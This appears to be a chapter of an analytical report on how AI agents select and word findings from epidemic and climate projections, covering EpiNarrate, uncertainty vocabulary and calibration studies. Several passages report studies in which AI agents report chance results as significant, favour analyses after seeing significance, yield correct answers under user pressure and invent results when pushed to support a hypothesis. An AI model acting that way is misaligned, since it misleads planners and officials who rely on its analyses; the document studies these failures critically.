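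Current agents don't solve this problem on their own. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test chosen in advance would come out significant 5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 percent of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88 percent, and the highest rate among the four was 98 percent. Some agents corrected for multiple comparisons, but the correction didn't work because they had chosen which analyses to include in it after seeing the data.

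The request was likely to cause problems, because asking for something "compelling" is almost an instruction to search for it. But a planner who asks an agent for the most important changes in a climate dataset makes much the same request.

### How EpiNarrate limits the choice

One remedy is to decide which comparisons make sense before a language model writes anything. EpiNarrate, the public health system that Datta and colleagues published in July 2026, works this way. An invented table with five scenarios shows the steps:

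| Scenario | Who is offered a booster | Campaign starts | Projected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody | – | 1,000 |
| B | High-risk groups | August | 850 |
| C | High-risk groups | June | 830 |
| D | All ages | August | 820 |
| E | All ages | June | 800 |

The layout copies Round 19 of the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. Eight teams contributed to that round, according to the modelers' own paper, *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (2026).

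EpiNarrate first uses a language model to break each written scenario description into scenario axes, the separate choices that define the scenario. Here the axes are the target group and the start date. The model labels the target group as primary, because it is the policy itself, and the start date as a modifier, because it is only a detail of how the policy is carried out.

The system then arranges these values in a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. "High-risk groups" ranks above its two versions, August and June. "High-risk groups" and "all ages" are different policies, so neither ranks above the other. Scenarios under the same heading can be pooled, which gives an average of 840 deaths for B and C and 810 for D and E.

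There are 90 ways to set one group of these five scenarios against another. Three rules reduce them to eight:

| Rule | Permitted comparison | Deaths | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scenarios differ on one axis | B to C | 850 to 830 | −2.4% |
| | D to E | 820 to 800 | −2.4% |
| | B to D | 850 to 820 | −3.5% |
| | C to E | 830 to 800 | −3.6% |
| No boosters against one policy, pooled over start dates | A to B and C | 1,000 to 840 | −16% |
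| | A to D and E | 1,000 to 810 | −19% |
| Two pools that match on the other axis | B and C to D and E | 840 to 810 | −3.6% |
| | B and D to C and E | 835 to 815 | −2.4% |

For instance, the rules exclude comparing C with D. D offers boosters to everyone but also starts two months later, which hides most of the benefit. Deaths fall by only 1.2 percent from C to D, so a careless writer could report that offering boosters to everyone hardly helps.

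The real system did not fully follow its rules. Datta and colleagues' comparison table for Round 19 also compares scenario A with B and D together, which mixes two target groups. Their sample summary attributes 16.7 percent fewer deaths to "classic immunization timing alone", but nearly all of that reduction comes from vaccinating people at all, not from the start date.

Even a few comparisons produce many results when repeated across 50 states, several age groups and two outcomes. EpiNarrate picks out notable state results using the principle of maximum entropy. It builds the most even table that still adds up to certain known totals, then treats values far from those in the table as surprising.

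In a simplified case, three states in one region each expect 200 hospital admissions per 100,000 people, and boosters prevent another 40, 40 and 100. The regional totals are 600 and 180, so the most even table gives every state 200 admissions and 60 prevented ones. With M for the actual value, F for the expected value and p for the expected value's share of its row, the score is

z = (M − F) / √(F(1 − p))

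For the third state, p is 60/260 and z is (100 − 60) / 6.8, or about 5.9. The system keeps the findings with the highest scores and limits how many can come from the same measure, so that the list does not repeat versions of one finding.

The language model writes the summary's bullet points last. Before each one, it must list the comparisons it is using, copy their values, show any arithmetic and confirm that every number in the bullet appears in this working. Software then moves the working from the public text to a log. Another program finds permitted comparisons that are missing from the log, so that the model can be prompted again if it has skipped too many.

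### The test on three rounds

To measure coverage, Datta and colleagues had a language model split the experts' key takeaways into separate findings and give each summary full, half or no credit for each finding. A summary's score is its total credit divided by the number of findings.

| Round | EpiNarrate: claims verified | EpiNarrate: coverage | GPT-5.5: claims verified | GPT-5.5: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
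| 19 | 100% of 30 | 0.78 | 100% of 13 | 0.35 |
| 18 | 89% of 34 | 0.44 | 88% of 28 | 0.40 |
| 17 | 100% of 26 | 0.62 | 100% of 15 | 0.28 |

The two were equally correct, and EpiNarrate covered about twice as much in two of the rounds. It used Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model than GPT-5.5.

The partial order seems to account for much of the gain. When Datta and colleagues removed it, the numbers stayed correct but coverage fell from 0.78 to 0.28, because the model missed many valid comparisons. When they removed the written working, the model made 46 numerical claims instead of 30, and only 70 percent of them passed.

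The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less fair than it looks, because GPT-5.5 received only a random sample of the table's rows, with three quantiles for each. If the row for an important scenario was missing, GPT-5.5 could not have reported its results. EpiNarrate had the full data and a prepared list of comparisons. It also learned the experts' style from their takeaways in the other rounds, which also show what experts usually choose to report. Giving GPT-5.5 the same comparison table would separate the effect of the rules from that of the data.

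The coverage scores are also shaky. The 0.78 is based on seven expert findings, four fully covered and three partly covered. The list of findings seems to have changed from one system to the next. Seven findings with half credit for partial coverage can only produce multiples of one fourteenth, but other systems in that round scored 0.17 and 0.33. In Round 18, the gap of 0.04 between EpiNarrate and GPT-5.5 is too small to mean anything.

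Correctness has similar problems. The model that checked the claims accepted a number if it appeared in the writing model's own log, and it counted dates and age ranges as verified numbers. The sample summary for Round 19 scored 100 percent even though it states that moving to boosters for all ages with an early start would increase deaths by 2.6 percent. By the summary's own figures, 2.6 percent is the change from all ages back to high-risk groups only, and the next bullet point reports that expanding boosters to all ages reduces deaths. The verifier passed the claim because the value was in the table, but a health official could have concluded from it that a wider campaign increases deaths.

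The test covered only three rounds with similar designs, so any of these scores could change in a repeat, and there is little reason to expect 0.78 elsewhere. I still trust the basic result that a list of permitted comparisons helps a model find more of what experts report, because the score drops a lot without the partial order and both versions used the same model and data.

### Why surprising results are often noise

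The maximum-entropy step had a separate, weaker test. An epidemiologist rated the 15 most surprising state results and would have kept a third of them in the final text. The coverage scores don't measure this step, and Datta and colleagues did not test the system without it.

Choosing findings by how surprising they are carries the same risk as searching 1,000 comparisons. The surprise score measures how far a value lies from the expected one but not how uncertain the projection is, so a state whose projection is mostly noise can outrank one with a smaller but more reliable difference.

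Eleven of the 15 results on the list concern places with fewer than 2.2 million people, such as Vermont, Alaska and Rhode Island, although only about a third of the states are that small. Chance could explain this pattern, because rates in small populations vary more by chance and so tend to fill both ends of any ranking. Some of the differences may still be real, since several of the states are neighbors in New England and could share a cause.

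The score also depends on the units. The same table holds percentages and rates per 100,000 people, and expressing a rate per million instead would triple its score even though the underlying data were the same. Alaska ranked first, with a score of 13.8, because people aged 65 and over account for 86 percent of its projected deaths. If the published formula was applied to the raw percentages, that score implies an expected share of only 20 to 30 percent. The national figure is 75 to 80 percent, so Alaska is slightly unusual at most.

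A safer rule would pull estimates for small states toward the regional average, then rank results by the difference divided by its uncertainty. The agent could also check whether a surprising value appears in each of several teams' projections.

### What happens to the intervals

EpiNarrate's comparisons use medians, and its printed sample summary gives percentages to one decimal place and no intervals at all.

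The experts did include uncertainty intervals. In Round 18, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub reported that if the virus evolved quickly to escape immunity, recommending boosters for everyone, not only for high-risk groups, would prevent a further 28,000 hospital admissions (95 percent interval 13,000 to 43,000) and 2,000 deaths (800 to 3,000). A planner weighing the cost of a universal campaign would want to know that the reduction in admissions might be half the estimated 28,000.

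A summary could omit all this without reducing its coverage, because the evaluation's list of findings excludes the experts' caveats. The figures above therefore show that EpiNarrate finds more of the main contrasts, but not that its readers learn how sure the modelers were.

Changing the prompt is not enough to add the intervals. The hub's data give quantiles for each scenario separately, and subtracting one scenario's upper limit from another's does not give the upper limit of the difference. For example, if a severe winter would raise deaths with and without boosters, both totals are very uncertain, but the number of deaths the boosters prevent may be known fairly well. To calculate an interval for the difference, the system needs matched results for both scenarios from each team. Without them, an agent can give an interval for each scenario but should report the difference without one.

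### Coverage in a short answer

Reporting every finding doesn't solve the problem, because a reader who gets 60 comparisons then has to choose which ones matter. Limiting length also limits coverage. If the experts consider seven findings important and an answer has room for three sentences, coverage cannot exceed 3/7, or about 0.43, unless some sentences report more than one finding.

Good sentences often do. For the invented booster table, an agent could write:

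> Every booster campaign in the study reduces deaths by 15 to 20 percent. Offering boosters to all ages or starting in June changes the total by only 2 to 4 percent.

These two sentences summarize all eight comparisons and put the findings in proportion, which a list of eight percentages would not. The range works here because all the results are in the same direction. If one campaign had increased deaths, a range showing only the sizes of the changes would hide that. The verifier caught this mistake in an EpiNarrate draft, which reported a reduction of "6.6% to 8.4%" when one of the three underlying values was an increase of 0.4%.

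EpiNarrate's final Round 19 summary had 13 sentences and the experts' had 12, so its higher coverage did not come from writing more. However, every sentence contained a number, and nobody tested whether the public could absorb the numbers.

Which findings an agent can leave out depends on the decision the summary is meant to inform. A summary for a drain engineer can omit autumn rainfall but must include the heaviest downpours. If the agent does not know what the summary is for, it should ask, or keep the findings that point in different directions and drop those that repeat others.

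### Leading and insistent questions

Users can also influence which findings an agent reports. *AI chatbots drop climate facts under pressure* (Thornhill Verma, November 2026) reports that many chatbots give up correct answers about climate when users disagree. The article is based on *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a study by UNESCO and University College London. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers tested up to 33 models in 13 languages and presented the results at the UN climate conference in Antalya on 16 November.

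The fullest figures are in *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The best models answered 88 to 96 percent of basic factual questions correctly. In a part of the study with 15 models, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly disputed correct answers. Every model eventually conceded at least once, and about 80 percent of the concessions came after the first objection.

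These were questions to chatbots about established facts. An agent with the rainfall data open can check an objection against it, which may matter a great deal. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, found that yielding depends mostly on the task, especially on how much work it takes the model to verify the user's claim, and that the user's tactic made almost no difference. For two models, the maximum reasoning setting cut concessions on hard puzzles from 19.2 and 12.5 percent to zero.

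Changing an answer after an objection can also be right. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that models with enough room to reason corrected their own mistakes more often than they gave up correct answers. But *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, for short factual answers, challenges that added no new information led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. A test that cuts replies short may therefore exaggerate how easily an agent would give in.

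A leading question is probably a greater risk than an insistent one for an agent that analyzes data, because it influences the agent before the agent has an answer to defend. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave some agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short paragraph stating a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and gave others the opposite belief. All the agents had the same data and were told to analyze it rigorously. Each tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

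The two camps got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results then diverged as each camp looked for explanations of results that did not fit. One agent took a negative estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support, while another saw almost the same estimate and decided it had to adjust for differences between countries. The final choice widened the gap further, to 72 percent of the gap between human research teams with opposing views on the same data.

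A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any connection between immigration and welfare attitudes. Reviewers were unlikely to notice the gap. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86 percent of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78 percent of a sample of 40.

Explicitly asking an agent for results that support a hypothesis has less predictable effects. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), agents were told to choose, among defensible approaches, the result closest to a hypothesis. Claude Code's verdicts in favor of the hypothesis rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, while the share of significant positive results from OpenAI's Codex fell from 15.8 to 5.0 percent. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) found that similar pressure did not reduce either agent's overall accuracy. But where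 both agents had correctly reported that an analysis could not be completed, under pressure they made up results from numbers in the published paper.

None of these studies used climate or epidemic projections. Still, an engineer who asks "How much drier will our summers get?" assumes that they will get drier, and the agent has many ways to confirm that assumption. Yang and colleagues advise users to state the question and not the answer they prefer. Telling the model to resist the user's assumption is a weaker remedy. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), such an instruction raised correct answers from Alibaba's Qwen by at most 7.2 percentage points. A developer could instead add a step that rewrites the question neutrally ("How does summer rainfall change?") before the analysis begins.

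### Templates, counter-findings and disclosure

A fixed reporting template removes most of the agent's freedom to choose which findings to report. For rainfall, it might require the median, the range, and the number of models projecting increases and decreases, under two scenarios, for both the seasonal total and the heaviest day. Specialists choose these items before anyone has seen the results, so neither a striking chance result nor a leading question can change them. The modeling hub already uses templates for its state summaries, while experts write the national one. However, templates leave out findings that nobody anticipated. If the town's main risk is rain on melting snow in March, a summary based on a summer rainfall template won't include it.

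A counter-finding rule lets the agent choose its headline but requires it to add the strongest result that points the other way. After "seven of ten models project less rain", it would have to mention the three that project more. The rule is easy to apply and would have exposed most of the omissions in the first table. However, it can create false balance. If 29 of 30 models agree, readers may give the one exception equal weight unless the agent states the count. An agent could also satisfy the rule with a weak counter-finding. The studies above did not test this rule.

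*When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves that some kinds of selective reporting leave exactly the same pattern of published results as honest reporting would, so analysts need to disclose what else they tried. Software can record these attempts far more easily for an agent than for a person, and the record should come from the software, not the agent's own account. Gunsilius and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but chose its analysis again 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

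They measured this by replaying the agent on random parts of the data, and the replays also allow a correction. Suppose an agent reports a finding with a p-value of 0.03. In the replays, it chooses the same analysis 60 percent of the time when that analysis gives 0.03 or less, but only 20 percent of the time otherwise. The corrected p-value is

(0.03 × 0.6) / (0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.2) = 0.085

so the finding is no longer significant. If the agent had chosen the analysis equally often in both cases, the value would have stayed at 0.03. In simulations, the correction brought false findings down to about 5 percent. It requires many runs, and it breaks down if the agent rarely returns to the same analysis, which is likely with a request like "find me something interesting". The theory also assumes independent observations, so it would need adapting for neighboring districts or successive summers.

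Miao and colleagues propose a different number, the m-value, which is the probability that a plausible analysis of the data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If 3 out of 100 defensible analyses show the town drying at least as fast as the agent reports, the m-value is 0.03, and the engineer should know that the other 97 showed slower drying. An agent run in their study cost about $1.68, so a few dozen runs would be affordable for a drain that costs millions, though not for every casual question. A result with a low m-value is unusual but may still be right, because the analysis behind it may be the only one that handles the data properly.

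For routine questions, the template is the best starting point, because it takes effect before the search begins and adds almost no work to each answer. It can include one free slot for an unexpected finding, and the software can fill in how many results the agent searched to find it. The engineer might then read that March rainfall rises sharply in one district, that the agent picked this out of 1,000 comparisons, and that about 50 of them would look significant by chance alone.

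## Putting likelihood and spread into words

Ten climate models project anything from 28 percent less summer rainfall to 11 percent more, with a middle value of about 8 percent less. The agent has decided to give the engineer these results, but it still has to put the spread into words, and a single word such as "likely" can imply a probability that nobody has calculated.

### Two kinds of uncertainty in one sentence

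If the agent writes, "I am 90 percent confident that summers will get drier," the engineer will take this as a 90 percent chance of less rain. But the figure does not correspond to anything in the ten simulations, and it may only reflect the language model's confidence that it opened the right files and read them correctly.

Uncertainty in the simulation data is separate from an agent's confidence in its own answer. An agent can be almost certain that three of the ten climate models project more rain, while the town's future rainfall remains uncertain. Or the models may agree closely while the agent doubts that it picked data for the right valley. If it then writes that "rainfall projections for the town are uncertain", the engineer will blame the climate models for a doubt that checking a map could resolve.

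*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two tasks for a language model: putting into words an uncertainty that another method has estimated, and both estimating the uncertainty and expressing it. An agent that describes an ensemble should do only the first. The five commercial models that Ulmer and colleagues analyzed did the second badly. The gap between how sure the models sounded and how often they were right reached 44 percent, and in the worst cases confident wording accompanied wrong answers more often than right ones.

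### How wording loses the spread

The simplest way to lose the spread is to report only the mean. "Summer rain decreases by 8 percent" sounds like a result all ten models share, but none of them projects exactly that. The mean can even be far from every model's projection. If five models projected 20 percent less rain and five projected 20 percent more, an agent could average them and write "little change expected".

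The word "will" turns a projection into a prediction. Replacing it with "could" is not enough, because "rainfall could decrease by 8 percent" is true of almost any town under any scenario. The sentence needs to state the condition ("if emissions follow this path") and the range.

Merging emissions scenarios hides a choice that society has yet to make. If rainfall decreases by 8 percent under moderate emissions and 14 percent under high emissions, "about 11 percent" describes neither scenario. "Between 8 and 14 percent" is also misleading, because the engineer will read it as the full uncertainty when it covers only the difference between two averages. The models disagree by far more than that within a single scenario.

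The most technical mistake is to report the standard error of the mean as if it were the range of results. For the ten models, the standard error is 12.1 / √10, or 3.8 percentage points, so an agent might write that rainfall will decrease by "7.8 percent, plus or minus 3.8". That interval, from 4.0 to 11.6 percent less rain, contains only two of the ten models. As with the rainfall trend from 50 runs, the margin describes uncertainty in the average, not the range of what might happen to the town.

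An agent can also leave out the extremes of a range by reporting only its middle. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) encourages lead authors to describe the extremes, because an improbable outcome can still do great damage. For a reservoir, the model projecting 28 percent less rain may matter more than the median.

### The IPCC's two scales

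The same instructions define the best-known vocabulary for climate uncertainty. Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities:

| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100 percent), "more likely than not" (above 50 percent) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5 percent). The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Their boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy. Where the evidence allows, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a probability range, such as 90 to 95 percent, to these words.

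A separate scale expresses confidence in a finding as "very low", "low", "medium", "high" or "very high". Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings. Confidence is a judgment about how well founded a statement is, and according to the instructions it should not be read as a probability.

One sentence can express both likelihood and confidence. In its 2021 report, the IPCC estimated how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The "very likely" range runs from 2 degrees Celsius, with high confidence, to 5 degrees, with medium confidence. The confidence levels show that the evidence against warming below 2 degrees is stronger than the evidence against warming above 5 degrees, which "very likely" alone could not convey.

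An agent can easily mix up the confidence and likelihood scales, since "we have high confidence that rain will decrease" and "rain will very likely decrease" mean much the same in everyday English. Specialists have trouble too. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that critics have found the framework inconsistently applied and its scales hard to tell apart, yet the IPCC has not updated it since 2010. The IPCC's next assessment of the physical science was still a first draft under review in autumn 2026, so the 2021 report remains the latest model for an agent to follow.

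### When a count can become "likely"

If seven of ten simulations show drier summers, an agent with the table in its prompt might call drier summers "likely". Its arithmetic would be correct, because "likely" starts at 66 percent and seven of ten is 70 percent.

Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to base a likelihood on ensemble runs, but confidence in the finding should be high or very high, and authors must state their assumptions and estimate how much the models' shared structure could mislead them. The town's ensemble meets none of these conditions. It is an ensemble of opportunity, and nobody has assessed how well its models simulate the town's summer storms.

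The count is also fragile. If the three driest models share a program and are counted as one, the share falls to 63 percent, below the cutoff for "likely". The model at −3 percent could easily show an increase if its modelers reran it from another starting point, which would leave six dry models out of ten. Even if the models were ten independent random draws from all possible climates, seven dry results would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 40 to 89 percent, a range that starts within "about as likely as not" and ends just below "very likely".

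"About as likely as not" means that the chance lies between 33 and 66 percent. The instructions forbid using it to express a lack of knowledge, so it would not be a safe compromise. When authors can give a range but no probability for it, they are supposed to report the range with a level of confidence. When the change could go either way, they should explain what would cause a change in each direction. For the town, the agent can give the range and both counts, and leave the confidence level to a specialist.

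With many runs of a single model, where counting members does give a probability, the agent could fairly write "likely in this model".

### Nine language models and a hundred forecasts

These rules help only if a language model can match words to numbers. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested this in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. Their setup assumes that another program has already made a forecast and the language model only has to describe it.

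They built 100 artificial forecasts, each a bell-like curve of possible probabilities for an event. One setting, m, set the curve's peak to one of ten values from 5 to 95 percent. The other, k, took ten values from 50 to 950 and acted like the number of past observations behind the forecast, so a higher k gave a narrower curve. Each curve is a Beta distribution with parameters m(k − 2) + 1 and (1 − m)(k − 2) + 1.

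A language model received 100 random draws from a curve, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and had to pick one term for likelihood and one for uncertainty. The likelihood options were the seven IPCC terms in the table above. The uncertainty options were "completely certain", "highly certain", "somewhat certain", "somewhat uncertain", "considerably uncertain", "highly uncertain" and "completely uncertain". The prompt listed the terms without defining them.

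The researchers presented the forecasts as predictions about floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants or the northern lights. They repeated every case ten times at each of ten temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words.

The calibration score measures whether stronger terms go with higher numbers. It compares every pair of forecasts that received different terms. Let x be the value for the forecast with the lower-ranking term and y the value for the one with the higher-ranking term. The pair earns

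φ(x, y) = 1 if y > x, 0.5 if y = x, and 0 if y < x

J is the sum of φ over all these pairs, and J_max is the number of pairs. A penalty then lowers the score of models that use few of the terms. If a model uses g of the seven,

score = (J / J_max) × (log g / log 7)

Suppose a model calls events with chances of 10 and 60 percent "unlikely", and events with chances of 40 and 90 percent "likely". Of the four pairs with different terms, only the pair of 60 and 40 percent is in the wrong order, so J / J_max is 3/4. The model used two terms, so the penalty is log 2 / log 7, or 0.36. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.27.

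Consistency is measured separately, as the share of repeated answers that match. The averages were as follows:

| Model | Likelihood: calibration | Likelihood: consistency | Uncertainty: calibration | Uncertainty: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
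| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the test, handled likelihood almost perfectly. It assigned one term to each peak value and moved up the scale step by step. Its terms also fitted the published percentages, with an average distance of 8 points from the middle of each term's range.

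It did far worse on uncertainty, though its score of 0.37 was still the highest. The models mostly used moderate terms such as "somewhat certain", however wide the curve was. GPT-5.4 also gave the same answer every time, so a developer who checked it by asking again would have found nothing wrong.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues suspected that the models had trouble working out the statistics from 100 raw numbers, so they supplied m and k directly in the prompt. No model improved on either task, although the subject of the forecast now affected the wording less. The researchers concluded that the difficulty lies in choosing the words.

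### What the uncertainty score measures

The low scores partly reflect how the researchers measured uncertainty. They ranked the forecasts by k, but the width of a curve also depends on where it peaks. A forecast with its peak at 95 percent and a k of 50 has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, while one with its peak at 45 percent and a k of 150 has a standard deviation of 4.0. The second forecast ranks as more certain because its k is higher, but its draws are more spread out. A model that judges certainty from the draws will rank the two in the opposite order and lose credit.

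When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues ranked the forecasts by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.33 to 0.54. Variance is probably the fairer measure, since a reader cares about the spread.

The penalty also limits scores. A model that uses three of the seven terms can't score above 0.56, even with every forecast in the right order. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that this may lower the scores of models that sensibly avoid extreme language about floods or cancer. There was also little reason to use the extreme terms here. Even the widest of the 100 curves has a standard deviation of only about 7 points, so "completely uncertain" would have been a strange description of any of them.

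The penalty does not fully explain GPT-5.4's score of 0.37. If the model used four terms, it put about half of the pairs in the right order by k, which is no better than chance, and about 80 percent in the right order by variance. Its wording therefore seems to reflect spread, but only roughly.

The likelihood terms also had an advantage because a large model has probably seen their published percentages many times. "Somewhat certain" has no published values like these, and a k of 450 doesn't correspond to any particular word. The experiment therefore shows how models use undefined words, but it did not test whether defining them in the prompt would help.

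### What models mean by "unlikely"

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) tests the reverse task, turning words into numbers. It compares the numbers 19 models gave for 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", with averages from 20 studies of people.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people do and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the words in between, the models tended to give higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 percent on average and people at about 37 percent. The shift may be slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for that is weak. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but did not remove the shift, and it increased the disagreement between models.

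Petridis and colleagues also tested how consistently each model converts between numbers and words. A model received a number and chose a word for it, then converted that word back into a number in a separate query. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 missed by 15.0 and GPT-5.4-nano by 26.8, which is worse than answering 50 every time (an average error of 25). If one agent summarizes another's text, even a good model will shift the probabilities a little at each step, so agents should pass numbers to each other and convert them to words only at the end.

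The two studies suggest opposite errors. In the test with artificial forecasts, all nine models tended to choose terms that were too strong for the numbers, though GPT-5.4 did so only slightly. The models in the August test attached higher numbers to the words than people do, which should lead them to choose terms that are too weak. Different models and different standards of comparison may explain this. Either way, a developer can't correct the wording by moving every term one step down the scale.

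Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied language models' confidence in their own answers. They collected human ratings for 115 expressions and used them to convert the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 into numbers. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the hedges separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics, they did worse than chance.

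Both models are old, but the mismatch is serious enough that Duan and colleagues fit a separate conversion table to each model to correct it. Each table is based on how often the model's answers were right when it used each expression. Software can use such a table to flag doubtful answers, but an engineer reading "possible" in a report has no access to it.

The newest model in any of these tests is GPT-5.5, which newer models have surpassed. Large models already handled likelihood terms well by mid-2026, so current ones probably do too, but it is unclear how well they handle spread.

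### Letting software choose the word

A program can choose the right likelihood term for a known probability without error, because this requires only a table lookup. The language model can then write the rest of the sentence. Weather forecasting had a version of this method more than twenty years ago.

SumTime-Mousam, a computer program, wrote marine forecasts for offshore oil rigs from simulation output. A sample in *Acquiring Correct Knowledge for Natural Language Generation* (2011) reads "Partly cloudy becoming overcast with light rain around midnight." The program was used commercially and drafted about 150 forecasts a day, which human forecasters edited before clients saw them.

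To find the right words, its developers compared professional forecasts with the simulation data the forecasters had in front of them. They expected to learn which word went with which number, but *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (Reiter, Sripada and colleagues, 2005) reports that the forecasters differed a great deal, both in the words they preferred and in what they meant by the same word.

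Some people took "by evening" to mean 6 p.m. and others midnight, which matters to somebody who plans to unload a supply boat at 9 p.m. Almost everyone agreed on what "by midnight" meant, according to a blog post by Arria, a company that sells text-generation software. The developers wrote fixed rules that linked data to words, and left out words that few forecasters used or that people understood differently.

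They then asked 73 readers of marine forecasts to compare texts for five sets of weather data. Reiter describes three versions of each text: one by the program, one by a human forecaster, and a hybrid with the human's content in the program's wording. The hybrid helped separate the effect of the wording from that of the choice of facts. The readers tended to prefer the program's texts to the human ones, partly because of the wording. But they were specialists stating a preference, and nobody tested whether the program's texts led them to make better decisions. Also, the rules covered times and winds, where the right answer is much clearer than it is for the chance of drier summers.

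*Too many numbers and worse word choice* found that readers had more trouble understanding news articles produced with automation, even after editors had revised them. This is a good reason to keep the language model in the process rather than rely on purely automatic text. The model can write a readable paragraph for a town engineer or a schoolteacher, as long as it can't change the phrase that expresses the uncertainty.

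Software would calculate the counts and the range, apply the rules for likelihood terms, and give the language model a finished phrase to include word for word. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call for remedies at the wording stage but did not test any. Software like this would have two obvious weak points. A fixed cutoff makes 65 and 67 percent sound like different kinds of result, so the number should appear next to the term. The model could also follow a neutral phrase with "the town should therefore plan for drier summers", so the surrounding text needs checking too.

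### A forecast that can admit ignorance

A table of probabilities has no entry for "we don't know". If a coin has come up heads in half of 100 flips, a statistician will give even odds on the next flip. A commentator might also give even odds on a match between two teams they know nothing about. Lawson (2026) uses this contrast in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* to argue for forecasts based on possibility, and proposes a scorecard for judging them.

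In such a forecast, each outcome gets a value π between 0 and 1 for how plausible it is, and the values need not add up to 1. Two further numbers follow from these values:

ignorance = 1 − (largest π)

conditional necessity of an outcome = 1 − (largest π among the other outcomes) / (largest π overall)

Ignorance is high when the forecaster finds no outcome well supported. Conditional necessity measures how much better supported an outcome is than the alternatives. To get probabilities, Lawson sets the ignorance aside as a separate "unsure" share and divides the rest in proportion to the π values.

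The method does not say how to enter a vote among climate models. The crudest way is to use the shares directly, with 0.7 for "drier" and 0.3 for "wetter". Ignorance is then 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the conditional necessity of "drier" is 1 − 0.3/0.7 = 0.57. The remaining 0.7 splits into 0.49 for drier and 0.21 for wetter:

| | Simple count | With ignorance set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Drier | 70% | 49% |
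| Wetter | 30% | 21% |
| Unsure | – | 30% |

If the uncertain share could belong to either outcome, the chance of drier summers is between 49 and 79 percent. This range crosses the threshold for "likely", so a cautious program would not use the term.

However, the 30 percent has little basis, because it is just the share of models that disagreed with the majority. If all ten models had projected less rain, the ignorance would be zero, even if they shared the same mistake. It would be better for specialists to set the ignorance based on how well the models simulate past rainfall in the region. If they judged it to be 20 percent and kept the ratio of seven to three, the result would be 56 percent drier, 24 percent wetter and 20 percent unsure. The engineer could then ask them why they chose 20.

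Lawson suggests passing these few numbers to a language model in place of large weather fields, and mentions early work in which this greatly reduced invented content, but gives no figures. The scorecard has been tried only on 800 days of synthetic forecasts. In an earlier paper, *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (2024), Lawson acknowledged that the theory needs more accessible language before the public can use it, as a phrase like "conditional necessity 0.57" shows. For now, the method is more useful inside the software, for deciding when to withhold a likelihood term, than in the text that the engineer reads.

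For the town, a simple set of rules would be enough:

| Test | Result for the town | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Have specialists approved a way to turn this ensemble into a probability? | No | Use counts and no likelihood term |
| Do all the runs share a scenario? | Yes | Name the scenario |
| Do all the models agree on direction? | No, seven of ten project less rain | Give both counts and the full range |
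| Does each model have several runs? | No | Mention that chance explains part of the disagreement |

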